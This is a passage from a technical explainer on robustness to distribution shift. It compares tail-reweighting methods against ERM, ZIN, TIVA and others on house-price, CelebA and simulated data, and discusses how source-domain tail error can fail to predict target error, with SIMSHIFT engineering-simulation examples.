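With β = 7, a case with a loss of 9 would get e (about 2.7) times the weight of a case with a loss of 2. A very large β gives equal weights, and a β near zero puts all the weight on the highest loss. CVaR instead weights the whole tail equally and gives no weight to anything outside it.

Wang and colleagues trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on houses built between 1950 and 2000. The table shows the methods trained without environment labels, but it leaves out two weaker or closely related ones. ZIN, TIVA and OOD-TV-Minimax are earlier methods that infer environments from other information, such as the year of construction. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

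| Method | Mean MSE | Worst-environment MSE |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.466 ± 0.006 | 0.642 ± 0.018 |
| ZIN | 0.353 ± 0.057 | 0.518 ± 0.093 |
| TIVA | 0.359 ± 0.027 | 0.466 ± 0.039 |
| OOD-TV-Minimax | 0.363 ± 0.065 | 0.489 ± 0.076 |
| Environment-conditioned tail reweighting | 0.345 ± 0.059 | 0.457 ± 0.057 |

ZIN has a lower mean error than TIVA and OOD-TV-Minimax but a higher error in the worst environment. Neither reversal is reliable, because there were only three runs and the standard deviations are large. The new method's lead over TIVA is also well within the variation. The gap between ERM and the other four methods is more convincing, and it appears in both metrics.

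The CelebA results without label noise show more clearly that the tail can add information. TIVA and EIIL, which both infer environments, each had a mean accuracy of about 69.5%, but their worst-environment accuracies were 59.4% and 49.5%, respectively. EIIL's worst-environment accuracy varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

It is less clear that the tail weights themselves produce the new method's gains. Wang and colleagues varied their concentration in a simulation where a misleading input nearly always agrees with the label in training and usually disagrees with it in the test. With an aggressive weighting network, they obtained these averages over five runs:

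| β | Effective sample size, share of actual size | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 0.15% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69.0% |

In this simulation, accuracy collapsed at small β, where nearly all the weight fell on a handful of cases. It was highest at large β, where the weights were almost equal and training hardly favoured the tail. A separate set of runs with a gentler weighting network had an effective sample size of 83% and an accuracy of 69.6%, barely above the result with almost equal weights.

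Using the same weights for the prediction loss and the penalty seems to matter more. When Wang and colleagues weighted only the prediction loss, worst-group accuracy fell from 68.4% to 60.5% in the same setting. But the weights were also far more concentrated in that version, with an effective sample size of 8% instead of 70%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing them.

### Hard cases that the source doesn't contain

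Even with clean labels and little noise, training on the source's tail can't prepare a model for errors that first appear in the target. In their house-price experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on unstable patterns and recorded the worst-environment MSE on validation data and on the later houses. The validation figure stayed between 0.3534 and 0.3543, while the test figure ranged from 0.611 to 0.752. Choosing the penalty strength by the validation tail would have meant picking almost at random among models whose target tails differed by up to 23%. In the FMoW satellite experiment, by contrast, selecting by the source tail did identify the model that performed best on later images.

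*SIMSHIFT* has cases of both kinds in regression, so tail error on the source gives no guarantee for the target. It splits engineering simulations by their input settings so that the source and target ranges don't overlap, and measures neural networks' errors on each. The networks train on labelled source simulations and on target inputs without their outcomes, and an adaptation method encourages them to represent both domains similarly.

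In a simulation of hot metal rolling, the networks GraphSAGE and Transolver had similar normalised errors on the source domain (0.020 and 0.023) but very different errors on the target domain (0.199 and 0.679). In sheet metal forming, Transolver's error barely changed, from 0.053 on the source to 0.055 on the target. These figures are averages over all the predicted quantities. How much a shift outside the source range increases error can therefore vary greatly between tasks.

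The plastic strain errors from the forming task allow a rough comparison of tails. In the two samples described earlier, the target had a slightly lower median error than the source but a slightly higher mean. Since no absolute error is negative, the lower half of the errors must average between zero and the median. The worst-50% error is twice the mean minus that average, which puts it in these ranges:

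| | Mean error | Lowest possible worst-50% error | Highest possible worst-50% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sample | 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.18 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Target sample | 2.21 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.42 × 10⁻⁴ |

The ranges overlap, so these summaries don't prove that the worst half became worse. If the lower half averages half the median in both samples, worst-50% error rises by 7%, about the same as the 6% rise in the mean. An evaluator who compared only the medians would conclude that the network did better on the target. The full list of errors would give both the worst-50% and the worst-10% error.

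Adapting a network to the target domain can lower its average error but make an important part of its output worse. In the forming task, adaptation cut Transolver's average target error from 0.072 to 0.055. Engineers also care about the stress along a line through the centre of the sheet, and the error in that stress rose from 0.032 to 0.132. Worst-10% error over all points of the sheet might also fail to reflect this increase if few of the points with the largest errors lie on that line.
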